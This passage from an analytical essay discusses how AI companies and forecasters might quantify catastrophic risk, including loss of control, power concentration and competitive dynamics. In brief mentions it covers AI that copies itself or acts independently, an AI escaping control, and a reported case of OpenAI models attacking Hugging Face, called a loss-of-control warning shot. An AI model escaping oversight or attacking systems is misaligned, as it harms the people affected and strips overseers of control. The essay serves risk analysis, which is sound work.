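Stelling and colleagues give the best argument for stating a number anyway. A company without an explicit risk tolerance still sets one through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders cannot examine it or see when the company loosens it. This danger is real because OpenAI and Anthropic both reserved the right to consider competitors' practices when judging whether their safeguards are adequate. A Bayesian would add that a company's decision to release a model already implies an upper bound on its estimate of the risk, as the town's decision not to build a flood barrier did.

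Cohere, another of the twelve companies, excluded risks from AI that acts or copies itself independently because it found that studies of their likelihood often lacked mature methods and clear accounts of how harm would occur. Narayanan and Kapoor would agree that such studies cannot justify a probability to a sceptic. Sienicki and Sienicki add that an apparently precise figure can hide differences in what people are estimating. Carlsmith and Bates, for instance, used different assumptions and time limits in their chains of estimates.

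Much of this disagreement disappears if one separates the risk a company will accept from the risk it believes it is running. An AI company could choose the limit it will accept, as aviation regulators chose one in a billion without having measured such a rate. Estimating the risk it is running requires evidence about escalation and permanence that nobody has. Cohere therefore has a good reason not to publish a probability of losing control, but that is a poor reason to leave the danger out of a safety policy. A company could publish its limit, the steps it has measured and the escalation rate it assumes, so that readers who doubt that rate could substitute their own.

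### Structural risks have no single event to count

Even that approach needs a sequence of steps leading to the harm, and competitive pressure, concentration of power and the erosion of institutions may not follow one. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how people could hand over more and more decisions to AI, lose the practical ability to take them back, and end up permanently without influence while remaining alive and prosperous. Handing over a decision is not itself the harm, and there may be no particular day on which people lose their influence.

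Structural causes also act by making other risks more likely. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts about "competitive dynamics", which they defined as a race that increases the chance of companies or states releasing unsafe systems. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. But a catastrophe from an unsafe system would also count as an accident, a misuse or a loss of control.

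Suppose a new model has a 2 per cent chance of causing a serious accident if its developer tests it fully, and a 6 per cent chance if the developer hurries. If rivalry makes the developer hurry half the time, the overall chance is 4 per cent, and rivalry accounts for 2 percentage points of it. An analyst who lists accidents at 4 per cent and rivalry at 2 per cent as separate risks, then adds them, counts the accidents due to rivalry twice. Reporting that rivalry doubles the risk of an accident is clearer, but it requires an estimate of what developers would do without rivals.

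The outcome is also hard to define. Saeri and colleagues placed global democratic collapse or irreversible authoritarian rule in the same harm level as a million deaths, but they acknowledge that such rule might be closer to more than 100 million deaths. People who disagree about how bad an outcome is, or about whether a weakened democracy has collapsed, can therefore give different probabilities even when they expect the same future.

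### What indicators can show

Economists can measure many of the trends behind these fears. Competition authorities, for example, measure concentration by adding the squares of companies' market shares. If four companies have 25 per cent each, the index is 4 × 25², or 2,500. If one grows to 50 per cent and the others split the rest equally, the index rises to about 3,300. Statisticians can also track employment by occupation, the share of government contracts that goes to each AI supplier, and the time companies spend testing models before release.

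None of these figures is a probability of catastrophe. To convert a concentration index of 3,300 into a probability, an analyst would need past cases in which a market reached that level, and would need to know whether people later lost political power in each case. Railways and oil were once highly concentrated too, but it is unclear whether they belong in the same reference class as AI.

Whether a rise or a fall in an indicator is dangerous may be unclear. Having fewer AI companies might reduce the pressure on each to hurry, but give the largest more power over everyone else. A fall in employment is also ambiguous, because a recession can cause it as well as AI, and people who lose their jobs may still have a vote.

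Forecasters can reply that they can ask narrower, conditional questions instead of predicting the whole catastrophe. For example, if one company has more than half the market for AI services at the end of 2028, will its government have opened a competition case by the end of 2030? Both parts of the question have a clear answer and a deadline, so a Bayesian can give a forecast today that a sceptic can score later.

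Saeri and colleagues' survey also collected conditional estimates, but for broader outcomes. Even if governments and companies adopted practical safeguards, the experts estimated a more than 10 per cent chance of catastrophe from concentration of power, and also from inequality and unemployment. Under that condition, their estimate for competitive dynamics no longer exceeded 10 per cent.

Conditional forecasts can be scored only when the condition comes true, so if each condition has a one in five chance, forecasters need 500 questions to get about 100 results. The forecasts also do not show whether the condition causes the outcome. For example, rapid AI progress might produce both high unemployment and a single dominant AI company, and breaking up the company would then do little for employment.

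### Whether better evidence would arrive in time

Developers could start testing now whether new models behave as their predecessors did. Before examining each new model, they could publish a forecast, based only on earlier models, of how often it will misbehave in a fixed set of tests. If 30 forecasts in a row were within a factor of ten of the observed rate, the clean-record rule would put the chance of a larger miss on the next forecast below about 10 per cent. This assumes that the next model is a similar step forward, because an unusually large advance could break the pattern.

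Measuring escalation requires incidents that go further than today's but stop short of disaster. OpenAI called its models' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI, a potential loss-of-control "warning shot", according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). Analysts could learn from such cases which safeguards failed and which held, as the nuclear regulator does. They would need consistent records, because counting a company's warning together with an actual break-in would distort any incident rate. The monitor of AI incidents and hazards run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, includes an entry for Anthropic's August report (*Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report*, OECD, 2026).

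Nuclear engineers learned a great deal from Three Mile Island, an accident that stopped short of disaster. AI researchers could learn from accidents in the same way if serious failures grow gradually, but not if the first one to escape control is irreversible. Small failures alone can't establish which is the case, and direct evidence that a loss of control is permanent could come only after it had happened.

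Structural changes may be slow enough to leave more time for measurement. A government could test each year how long it would take to replace an AI supplier or run an agency without AI. If that time rose from two weeks to two years, officials would have measured a loss of independence well before it became permanent. They would still have to decide how much dependence to allow without knowing when it becomes irreversible.
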